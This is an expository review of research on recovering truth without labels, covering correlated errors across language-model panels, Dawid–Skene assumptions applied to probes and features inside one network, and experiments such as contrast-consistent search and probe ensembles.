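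*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a collection of more than 12,000 questions with up to ten options. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. If they had picked wrong options at random, about 23% of the models would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, so on some questions every model chose the same wrong answer.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. This is weak evidence for the paper's view that the vote wastes much collective knowledge, because at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions.

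### Why free-form answers favour agreement

The most encouraging results come from mathematics. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem and compared ways of choosing among them. *Self-consistency* picks the most common of the 12 answers. Liu's "jury" has four models from different developers, including Qwen3-235B, solve the problem separately, then picks the solution whose answer matches the most jurors' answers. Neither method uses an answer key.

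On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, self-consistency got 11 right and the jury got 17, the most possible with the available solutions. On OlympiadBench, a set of 674 problems above school level, self-consistency scored 65.4% and the jury scored 72.6%. Among methods without access to the answers, the jury did best on all seven benchmarks, although its lead over self-consistency on the science benchmark GPQA was within the margin of error.

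These models' errors were no more independent than those of Kohli's judges. The average correlation between models from different developers was 0.47, compared with 0.39 for the judges on MNLI. It was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model. But this correlation measures only whether models fail on the same problems. The jury can still choose the right answer if the models that fail give different wrong answers.

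Suppose five models are each right 40% of the time, independently. On a yes-or-no question, the majority is right only if at least three models are, which happens 32% of the time. Suppose instead that the answer can be any number and that no two wrong answers match. Any two models that agree must then be right, so two correct answers are enough to win the vote. At least two of the five models are right 66% of the time.

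If wrong answers can match, this advantage shrinks. Liu describes the risk with a parameter s, the probability that a model that errs gives one particular tempting answer. All M models then give that answer with probability

s^M · Pr(all M are wrong)

In practice there can be several tempting answers, so Liu's main predictions add up this probability over them. The measured results differ greatly between benchmarks:

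| Benchmark | Accuracy when all four models agree | Problems on which all four give the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 100% | 0% |
| MATH-500 | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| GPQA | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 70.2% | 14.3% |

Because MMLU-Pro questions have only ten options, many wrong answers must coincide. But free-form answers can also coincide when models make the same assumption. In one physics problem, all four models set up the calculation the same way and answered 2,500 revolutions instead of the 3,536 in the answer key. In mathematics, all four gave the same wrong answer to 4.0% of the OlympiadBench problems, a higher share than on GPQA.

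Liu's and Kohli's results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Liu mainly compares a panel of different models with repeated answers from one model, and acknowledges that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal. When Liu matched the panels for accuracy, using different models instead of repeated answers raised the score by 12 to 17 points on AIME 2024, but changed it by only −0.8 to +3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA. The panel can vote without labels, but Liu's formulas for predicting its accuracy need a few hundred labelled problems from the same field.

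### Independent given the prompt, but not given the truth

In *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*, Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026) assume that different models' answers to the same prompt are independent. This seems to conflict with the correlations above, so they tested it by asking eight language-model classifiers 100 times about each of 20 prompts from a dataset on whether chatbot responses are unsafe. Within a prompt, the average correlation between two classifiers' answers was between −0.10 and 0.15. When they pooled all the prompts, it reached 0.69.

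Different models' answers to a fixed prompt are independent because each call to a model uses fresh randomness. When prompts are pooled, the models' errors are correlated because some prompts mislead all of them. The Dawid–Skene theorems assume that answers are independent given only the true label, so they require every prompt with the same label to be equally easy for a given model.

Suppose half of the responses are unsafe. In each class, half of the prompts are clear, and every model is right about them 90% of the time. The other half are misleading, and every model is right about them only 30% of the time. The models answer each prompt independently. Overall, each is right 60% of the time, so two models that were independent given the label would both be right on 36% of prompts. In fact, they are both right on

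½ × 0.9² + ½ × 0.3² = 45%

This gives their errors a correlation of 0.375, close to what Kohli found. Any two models agree on 70% of prompts, so the triplet formula gives each an estimated accuracy of 82%. As more models are added, the accuracy of the majority vote falls towards 50%, below that of a single model, because the majority of a large panel is right about nearly all the clear prompts and wrong about nearly all the misleading ones.

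The same distinction helps explain why difficulty seems to matter so little in Kohli's study, which measured difficulty by how much people disagreed. The items that mislead models aren't always the ones that divide people. Sorting items into three groups by human disagreement explained only 6.8% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one, and ten groups explained 13.5%. Finer groups based on which items are hard for models would explain more.

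Unlimited calls don't solve the problem. In the example, with a large panel, the prompts would fall into four clusters, in which 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% of the answers are "unsafe". As with the Ising model, you can't tell from the votes alone which clusters are misleading. Khalaf and colleagues avoid this by training on prompts with known labels, which lets their method learn how each model behaves on different kinds of prompt.

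## Which assumptions fail for features inside one neural network?

Prompts that mislead one language model often mislead others, so a panel of models provides fewer independent votes than it has members. Another idea is to use features inside a single model as the annotators. A model may internally represent the right answer to a question that people can't label, even if its output is wrong.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and transforms them through dozens of layers. A *feature* is a quantity computed from the activations, such as the value of one neuron or a weighted sum of many. A linear probe is a weighted sum with a threshold, so it labels each statement yes or no. The proposal is to treat many features or probes as annotators and recover the truth from their agreement.

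Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested something close to this. They combined 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the main directions in which the activations vary. Each probe joined the ensemble with a weight of 1 if it agreed with the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise. They hoped at least one of the concepts found without labels would be the right one.

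Dawid, Skene and their successors wrote about annotators, not features of a network, so applying their theorems to features is mostly inference. This includes all the examples below that use invented numbers.

### Shared inputs and shared computation

Features of one network are all computed from the same text through the same early layers, which were trained on the same data. If an early layer fails to distinguish two people called Smith, every later feature that relies on it repeats the mistake, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

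Networks also contain many near-copies of the same signal. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) searched the 348,160 feedforward neurons of the model Gemma 3 4B for ones that predict false answers. Across three datasets, 19 of the 22 neurons they selected had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with an unselected neuron. A method that assumes independence gives such near-copies too much weight, as it does with annotators who copy one another.

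A *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations into thousands of more specific features, doesn't reliably solve this. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a feature for punctuation may split into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, and many features are roughly mixtures of a smaller set. A general feature can also stop responding wherever a more specific one responds, so the two features' errors depend on each other.

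Linear probes have a further limitation. If φ is the list of activations and w_i contains probe i's weights, then adding the probes' scores with weights c_i gives

Σ_i c_i (w_i · φ) = (Σ_i c_i w_i) · φ

The right-hand side is a single linear probe, so combining 256 scores this way only chooses one direction in the activations. With many random probes, weighting them by the leading eigenvector of their covariance matrix approximately selects the direction in which the activations vary most, whatever concept that direction represents.

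There may also be few directions to choose from. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that its data effectively varied in fewer than 100 dimensions, although each list of activations contained 8,192 numbers. Thousands of probes on such data would largely repeat one another.

Human annotators also learn from the same books and struggle with the same items, so some of these problems differ only in degree. But a doctor can give different grades to the same form on different days, while a network's activations for a given text are fixed, apart from small numerical differences. Features can still be conditionally independent, because the theorems average over items, but that independence has to come from the items. The texts that one feature gets wrong must be unrelated to the texts that another gets wrong.

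Probes also differ from annotators because a researcher can make any number of them from one set of activations without collecting new evidence. The number of probes that agree therefore depends partly on how the researcher made them.

### Features have no built-in "yes"

The better-than-chance assumption is harder to justify for features than for people, because a feature is not an answer to the question of whether a statement is true. Reversing the signs of a probe's weights turns an accuracy of 60% into 40%, and both are equally valid probes. If a researcher draws random directions, the two versions are equally likely, so the average accuracy is 50%, the same as chance.

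Flipping probes until they agree doesn't determine which answer means "true". In Canavan and colleagues' procedure, an arbitrary first probe sets the orientation that later probes follow. When they evaluate probes trained without labels, they choose the orientation that best matches the true labels. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) also uses accuracy to choose the orientation. This is a reasonable way to measure how much information a probe contains, but it uses true labels to choose the orientation, which the votes alone can't do.

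A feature from a sparse autoencoder has a natural "on" state, but "on" usually means that something is present in the text, such as a city or an angry tone. Most features have nothing to do with truth, so it is unclear which population "most features are better than chance" refers to. The answer could change with a larger autoencoder.

A hundred irrelevant features that all respond to sport agree with one another, so a method that relies on agreement can give them the largest weights. Irrelevant features would do little harm if they behaved like independent guessers, because a good weighting would give them almost no weight.

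### Many variables besides truth

The Dawid–Skene model has one latent variable, the true label, but a network's activations also carry information about topic, sentiment and what people believe. Farquhar and colleagues argue that beliefs are especially hard to separate from truth, because a feature for someone's beliefs can satisfy the same consistency rules as a feature for truth. A person who accepts a statement will usually reject its negation, whether or not the statement is true.

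Farquhar and colleagues expect a network to have many such features, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps it predict text from the internet. They disagree with the suggestion that there may be only a few, which would let researchers list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. A probe may also track something other than beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) acknowledge that truth probes may instead track how coherent a statement is or how likely it is to appear in text.

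The number of classes is uncertain too. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) reports that language models have a third signal for statements that are neither true nor false given what the model has learned, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which uses invented names. A statistical model with two classes has to classify this statement as true or false. As the example of mild and severe illness showed, using too few classes can give wrong estimates even when the model fits the data perfectly.

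### Sixty features for belief and forty for truth

Suppose half of a set of statements are true, and common belief is right about 90% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones. Sixty features track common belief and forty track the truth. Each feature matches the variable it tracks on 90% of statements, which is a skill of 0.8, and its errors are independent of everything else.

Two features in the same group have an average product of votes of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Belief and truth have an average product of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so for one feature from each group the figure is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. If the leading eigenvector gives weight u to each belief feature and v to each truth feature, then

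60 × 0.64u + 40 × 0.512v = λu

60 × 0.512u + 40 × 0.64v = λv

The larger solution is λ = 57.9, with u = 1.05v. The belief features get more weight because there are more of them, and the method ranks the two groups in the wrong order:

| | Belief features | Truth features |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy implied by the leading eigenvector | 88.8% | 86.9% |
| Real accuracy | 82% | 90% |

On a statement where belief is wrong, an average of 54 belief features and 4 truth features vote for the false answer, and 42 features vote for the true one. With the eigenvector's weights, the vote matches belief on more than 99% of these statements, so it is right about 90% of the time overall. The 40 truth features alone would be right almost every time.

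Expectation–maximization makes the imbalance worse. If it starts from this vote, it in effect treats belief as the true label. It then estimates that the belief features are 90% accurate and the truth features 82% accurate, so it gives them log-odds weights of 2.20 and 1.52.

The second eigenvalue is 6.1, so the first accounts for 90% of the total. This is above the 80% that Parisi and colleagues saw on datasets where independence approximately held. The ratio of the two eigenvalues also easily passes the three-to-one rule from cultural consensus theory. The product check does detect the problem. For two features from each group, the product is 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41 when they are paired within groups and 0.512 × 0.512 = 0.26 when they are paired across groups.

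A researcher who notices this can separate the two groups of features, but the votes would be the same if the 60 tracked truth and the 40 tracked belief. The two recovered variables agree 90% of the time, and that agreement doesn't show which one is the truth.

Parisi and colleagues analysed the same mathematical structure in 2013. They proved that the covariance matrix has rank two when the panel contains one "cartel", a group of classifiers that all aim at the same target other than the truth. With enough items, the leading eigenvector gives the cartel no weight if its target is unrelated to the truth and the honest classifiers have the larger eigenvalue. In their simulations with such a target, the weighted vote was still nearly perfect when the cartel made up 20% of the panel, but every method failed when the cartel was large enough.

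They studied a small group of conspirators, but we have no reason to expect belief features to be the minority in a network trained to predict what people write. Even a minority can outweigh the majority, because a group's influence depends on the sum of its members' squared skills. Forty belief features with a skill of 0.8 have a sum of 25.6, compared with 21.6 for 60 truth features with a skill of 0.6. The eigenvector-weighted vote would then usually follow belief on contested statements, although a plain majority vote would usually follow the truth.

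### Reliability that changes with the subject

The Dawid–Skene model gives each annotator one confusion matrix for all items, so it assumes that an annotator's error rates depend only on an item's true label. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that truth probes trained on "larger than" statements about pairs of numbers were right about only 7% of "smaller than" statements in one model, and 55% in a larger model. A probe that tracked whether the first number is larger would be right about every "larger than" statement and wrong about every "smaller than" statement.

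Suppose half of the statements are of each kind, and three probes are each right about 95% of the first kind and 7% of the second. Even if their errors are independent within each kind, the average product of two probes' votes is

½ × 0.90² + ½ × (−0.86)² = 0.775

The triplet formula gives each probe a skill of 0.88, or an accuracy of 94%, but the real accuracy over all the statements is 51%.

Reliability also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that early-layer probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards. Middle-layer probes generalised well to negation.

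A researcher could estimate a separate confusion matrix for each subject, but would have to know where one subject ends and another begins, and decide for each subject which class means "true". Human reliability also varies between subjects, but a doctor who diagnoses measles well is unlikely to be wrong about mumps 93% of the time.

### Choosing features because they agree

A network has far more features than anyone would want to use, but keeping only those that agree best with the consensus can delete the only evidence of a second variable. In the 60-and-40 example, keeping the 60 features with the largest eigenvector entries removes every truth feature. The remaining belief features fit the one-coin model exactly and pass the product check.

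Selection also exaggerates agreement that arises by chance. If 10,000 independent guessers label 100 statements, the best will match the consensus on about 69. Choosing features on one set of statements and estimating their agreement on another corrects this error, but it doesn't restore the deleted truth features.

Cavus and colleagues found that selecting neurons can be unstable even with labels. When they repeated the selection on resampled data, two selections shared, on average, between 45% and 69% of the neurons that appeared in either. The selected neurons still predicted which answers were false, so a feature can be useful without being the only one that carries the signal.

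### Which assumptions could be restored?

Independence is the easiest assumption to restore in part. If researchers know which features share a circuit, they can merge them into one annotator or model them as depending on a shared hidden variable, as Jaffe and colleagues do with classifiers. Features from the same circuit would then no longer count as separate evidence, but errors that separate circuits learned from the same training data would remain.

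Separately trained networks would help more. Parisi and colleagues suggest that algorithms with different designs or independent sources of information may make nearly independent errors. A thousand features from each of three networks would still count as only three sources. Even separate networks may share errors, as Kohli's judges from different companies did. Networks trained on different collections of human writing could still learn the same popular misconception.

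Another option is to divide the input. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (2016) estimates a classifier's error without labels when the input has three parts, or "views", that are independent given the true label. A patient's scan, blood test and medical history might roughly meet this condition if the network processed each separately. A single sentence has no obvious division into such parts.

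A few trusted labels can determine the orientation, but the choice of items matters. Canavan and colleagues also try weighting probes by their accuracy on an easy labelled task, comparing numbers. If common belief is always right about the easy items, the belief and truth features in the 60-and-40 example will both score 90% on them and get equal weights. The vote on contested statements will then still favour belief by 58 to 42.

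Labels on contested statements are much more useful. Once the researcher has separated the two groups, each group's majority recovers its own variable almost perfectly, and the two majorities disagree on a tenth of the statements. Because one of the groups tracks the truth, one correct label on any of these statements shows which group it is. If neither did, the label would only show which group happened to be right about that statement.

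Sturgeon and colleagues show how to construct contested statements from claims that people once believed and that we now know to be false. For a model playing Charles Darwin, one such statement is "the luminiferous aether transmits light waves". Researchers can use these statements to test whether a feature follows the beliefs of Darwin's time or present-day knowledge, but not whether it follows the truth where present-day knowledge is wrong, because nobody can supply the correct labels for those cases.

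## What have experiments on network activations shown?

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find truth in a network's activations without any labels. They relied on a probe's agreement with itself instead of agreement between annotators. Exactly one of a claim and its negation is true, so a probe that tracks truth should accept one and reject the other.

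Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), answers each question both ways. "Are cats mammals?" becomes a text x⁺ that ends in "Yes" and a text x⁻ that ends in "No". From each text's activations, the researchers subtract the average over all texts with the same ending, so that the ending alone no longer separates the two groups. A linear probe then gives each text a probability p of being true. Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimise the average, over all questions, of

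[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term pushes one of the probabilities towards zero. The terms need no labels, but they don't determine whether a high p means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues scored the probe using whichever of the two meanings gave higher accuracy.

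On average over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time and a probe trained on labels 83.7%. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after an adjustment that made them give each answer equally often. CCS also seemed to resist misleading prompts. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before each new one, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the model's answers, so the drop may have come from the longer prompt rather than the wrong answers in it.

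### Any rule can satisfy the consistency condition

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can minimise the CCS loss without tracking truth. Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question q, such as 1 if q has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. Suppose a probe has p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The first term of its loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the second is zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question q is h(q).

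A second theorem shows how any trained probe's answers can be changed to match any chosen rule. Wherever the probe and the rule disagree, both probabilities are replaced with one minus their value. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The first term of the loss stays at 0.01, while the second falls from 0.04 to 0.01 because it rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. Farquhar and colleagues correct this asymmetry by also including 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) in the minimum, which makes the second term 0.01 before and after the change. Any labelling of the questions can then have the same loss, just as any labelling of the items is compatible with the votes when errors can depend on each other in any way.

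The theorems prove that these probes exist, but training may not find them. A linear probe can't represent most rules, so the outcome depends on which rules are easy to find from the network's activations. A useless rule that answers "yes" to everything is often very easy to find. When Gorbett and colleagues fitted CCS probes, solutions of this kind had a loss of about 0.0001, compared with about 0.01 for probes that tracked truth. Keeping the training run with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues did, can therefore select a useless probe over one that tracks truth.

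Farquhar and colleagues also showed that training does find irrelevant features. They asked the language model Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. They tested CCS, a clustering method, and principal component analysis (PCA), which uses the direction in which the difference between x⁺ and x⁻ varies most. All three fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews. PCA and clustering mostly sorted the prompts by the added word, and many CCS runs did so perfectly.

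In a more realistic version, the prompt included the random opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs, however. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word in her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. In a model trained to follow instructions, the probes predicted Alice's opinion only when the prompt repeated it several times.

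### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, require more than consistency between a claim and its negation. Their method uses a model's predictions instead of its activations. It searches for labels for a whole dataset such that the model can predict each label from all the others. The score of a set of labels is

α · Σ_i log Pr(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled items) − number of contradictions

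where y_i is the label of item x_i and α sets the balance between the two parts. Labelling two different answers to one maths problem as correct, for example, is a contradiction. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time, usually keeping only changes that raise the score. Wen and colleagues then trained the model on the resulting labels. The table gives its accuracy in percent:

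| Task | CCS | Trained on the method's labels | Trained on the dataset's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | | 79.7 | 80.5 |

People got only 60% of the blog posts right. The TruthfulQA result is especially relevant because the questions target common misconceptions, so the labels could easily have followed popular belief. Wen and colleagues couldn't check whether the model had been trained on the questions, but it was right only about 60% of the time before they applied the method.

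They also designed a task on which the method had to fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and labeled that one better. The prompt asked only which poem was better, and the method did no better than guessing. Preferring poems that mention the sun is coherent, since anyone who knows the rule can predict every label, but many other preferences are equally coherent and nothing in the search favored this one. The method's successes on other prompts suggest that the model already associated those prompts with something close to the right answer.

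### When another feature is more prominent

Canavan and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks make unsupervised methods look too good, because truth is often the most prominent feature in the benchmark data. They built datasets with a competing feature. In one, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the correct solution to a school maths problem from two candidates. The researchers picked one candidate at random and either told the model that a professor agreed with that candidate, added extra punctuation to it, or rewrote it in a different tense.

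The experiments compared CCS, PCA, several prompting methods, a probe trained on labelled number comparisons, a probe that combined this training with CCS, and the probe ensembles described in the previous section. For most methods, the professor's opinion reduced accuracy by more than ten percentage points. The extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than five points, and the tense changed it by less than two.

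Two other datasets also had competing features. LIAR contains political statements whose accuracy is unrelated to their political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, the labels from every method except the ensembles of PCA probes matched political leaning better than accuracy. The ensembles failed on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, where the prompt asked which comments were sexually explicit. Their labels matched toxicity about as well as explicitness or better, as did those of every other method except one that repeatedly feeds the model's own answers back to it as examples. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) conclude that ensembles help occasionally but not reliably. In the professor test, rescaling the probes so that those with the most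 variable scores didn't dominate the ensemble made the results worse.

The researchers' explanation is that these methods find whichever feature is most salient to the model. This is plausible, but they infer salience from which feature the methods found. Without a separate measure of salience, a developer can't predict whether a method will find truth on a new task.

They also tested two problems likely to arise in practice. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, no unsupervised method had more than a 75% chance of ranking a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. When they mixed maths problems with political opinions, which have no correct label, the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths. One method labelled every politically liberal answer as correct.

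### Do probes on different models share errors?

Gorbett and colleagues measured shared errors directly, using an answer key and probes trained on labels. They tested 15 models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets. They compared the models in pairs, which gave 498 combinations of model pair and dataset. The two probes in each comparison read the final layers of different models, so the study doesn't show how features within one model err together.

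A *false agreement* occurs when two models' outputs, or two probes, both accept a false claim. If f_1 and f_2 are the shares of false claims that each accepts, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, then the share that both accept is

f_1 f_2 + ρ √(f_1(1 − f_1)) √(f_2(1 − f_2))

The first term is what independent errors would produce, and the second is the effect of correlation. The researchers adjusted the models' outputs to say yes as often as the probes did, then compared the two:

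| | Outputs | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that both accept | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Part expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Part due to correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Error correlation ρ | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the greater accuracy of these probes, which use the difference between the average activations for true and false claims. Their errors were at least as correlated as the outputs' errors (0.28 compared with 0.25, a difference within the margin of error). Probes trained by logistic regression reduced false agreement from 14.5% to 8.8%, though their errors were clearly more correlated than the outputs'. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labels and the outputs weren't.

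Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between the main probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but it reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula shows why diversity helps so little. If two probes each accept 20% of false claims, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%, but the gain disappears if the more diverse probes accept 23%. On a dataset of simple factual statements, the pair with the least correlated errors had less accurate probes, so its false agreement rate was 4.9%, compared with 0.6% for the best pair.

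Gorbett and colleagues also fitted the Dawid–Skene model to the verdicts. Two models can't share more errors than the more accurate one makes, so the lower of their estimated error rates should cap the rate of false agreement. On film reviews, the actual rate exceeded this cap for 51 of 78 pairs of outputs and 53 of 78 pairs of probes. In each of these cases, Dawid–Skene had underestimated at least one of the two error rates.

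### What contradictions can prove

As an earlier section explained, two probes that both accept a claim and its opposite provably share an error. A probe that accepts the false claim in a pair of opposites has either accepted both claims (a contradiction, C) or accepted only the false one (a flip, F). For two probes, this splits false agreement into four parts:

Pr(C_1, C_2) + Pr(C_1, F_2) + Pr(F_1, C_2) + Pr(F_1, F_2)

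We can calculate the first part by counting the pairs in which both probes accept both claims. The other parts can't be negative, so the first is a lower bound on false agreement, which Gorbett and colleagues call the *consistency floor*.

Suppose two probes judge 100 pairs of claims, each containing one true claim and one false one. Both probes accept the false claim in 10 pairs, so their false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10 pairs, they also both accept the true claim. In another 80 pairs, the true claim is the only one they both accept. Someone without the answer key can tell that false agreement is at least 6%, because both probes accept both claims in 6 pairs. But in 84 pairs (the remaining 4 plus the 80), they both accept just one claim, and it could be the false one each time, so false agreement could be as high as 90%. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no method can narrow this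 range without labels or further assumptions.

If a probe never contradicts itself, the lower bound on its error rate inferred from contradictions is zero, however often it is wrong. A CCS probe with zero loss, for example, never contradicts itself because it accepts exactly one text from each pair. Training for consistency therefore removes the contradictions that would reveal a shared error.

The experiments show a similar effect. The table gives the percentage of false agreements that the floor detected. BoolQ contains questions about passages, RTE contains pairs of texts labeled by whether one follows from the other, and IMDB contains film reviews.

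| | Simple facts | BoolQ | RTE | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 98 | 74 | 71 | 85 |
| Outputs adjusted to say yes as often as the probes | 78 | 33 | 30 | 45 |
| Probes trained on one claim from each pair | 81 | 20 | 46 | 32 |
| Probes trained on both claims | 77 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

The first row is high partly because the models answer yes too readily and so accept both claims. For the probes trained on both claims, the floor detected only 5% of false agreements on BoolQ, where both probes flipped the pair in 73% of cases. The guarantee also requires exactly one claim in each pair to be true, which may be hard to ensure when a program writes the opposites.

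The floor doesn't show which of the other accepted claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier to find them, using labelled examples of false agreement. It had an 82% chance of ranking a random false agreement above a random correct one, but only 64% on datasets it hadn't trained on. One model's activations worked as well as both models' together. Probes trained to distinguish true claims from false ones did better, at 90%, on datasets they had trained on, so using a more accurate probe helped more than adding a second model's activations.

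### Probes within one model

There is much less direct evidence about probes on a single model. Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS and PCA on the same activations and found that they always agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. On yes-or-no questions, the extra agreement equals twice the covariance between the two methods' errors, so those errors were positively correlated. But the comparison covers only two methods. It also combines both classes, so it doesn't test whether the errors are independent given the true label.

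In Poulis and colleagues' study, the early-layer probes that ranked negated statements backwards came from layers 4 to 10 of one model. Anyone who treated these seven layers as separate annotators would have found them agreeing on wrong answers. The study doesn't report how often the probes were wrong about the same statements. Gorbett and colleagues also tried earlier layers and found little change in false agreement, but they always compared layers at the same depth in two different models.

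None of these studies measures how errors correlate across many features of one model when the true label is held fixed. Canavan and colleagues report the accuracy of their ensembles but not the correlations among the probes in them. Researchers with an answer key could calculate those correlations separately for true and false statements.
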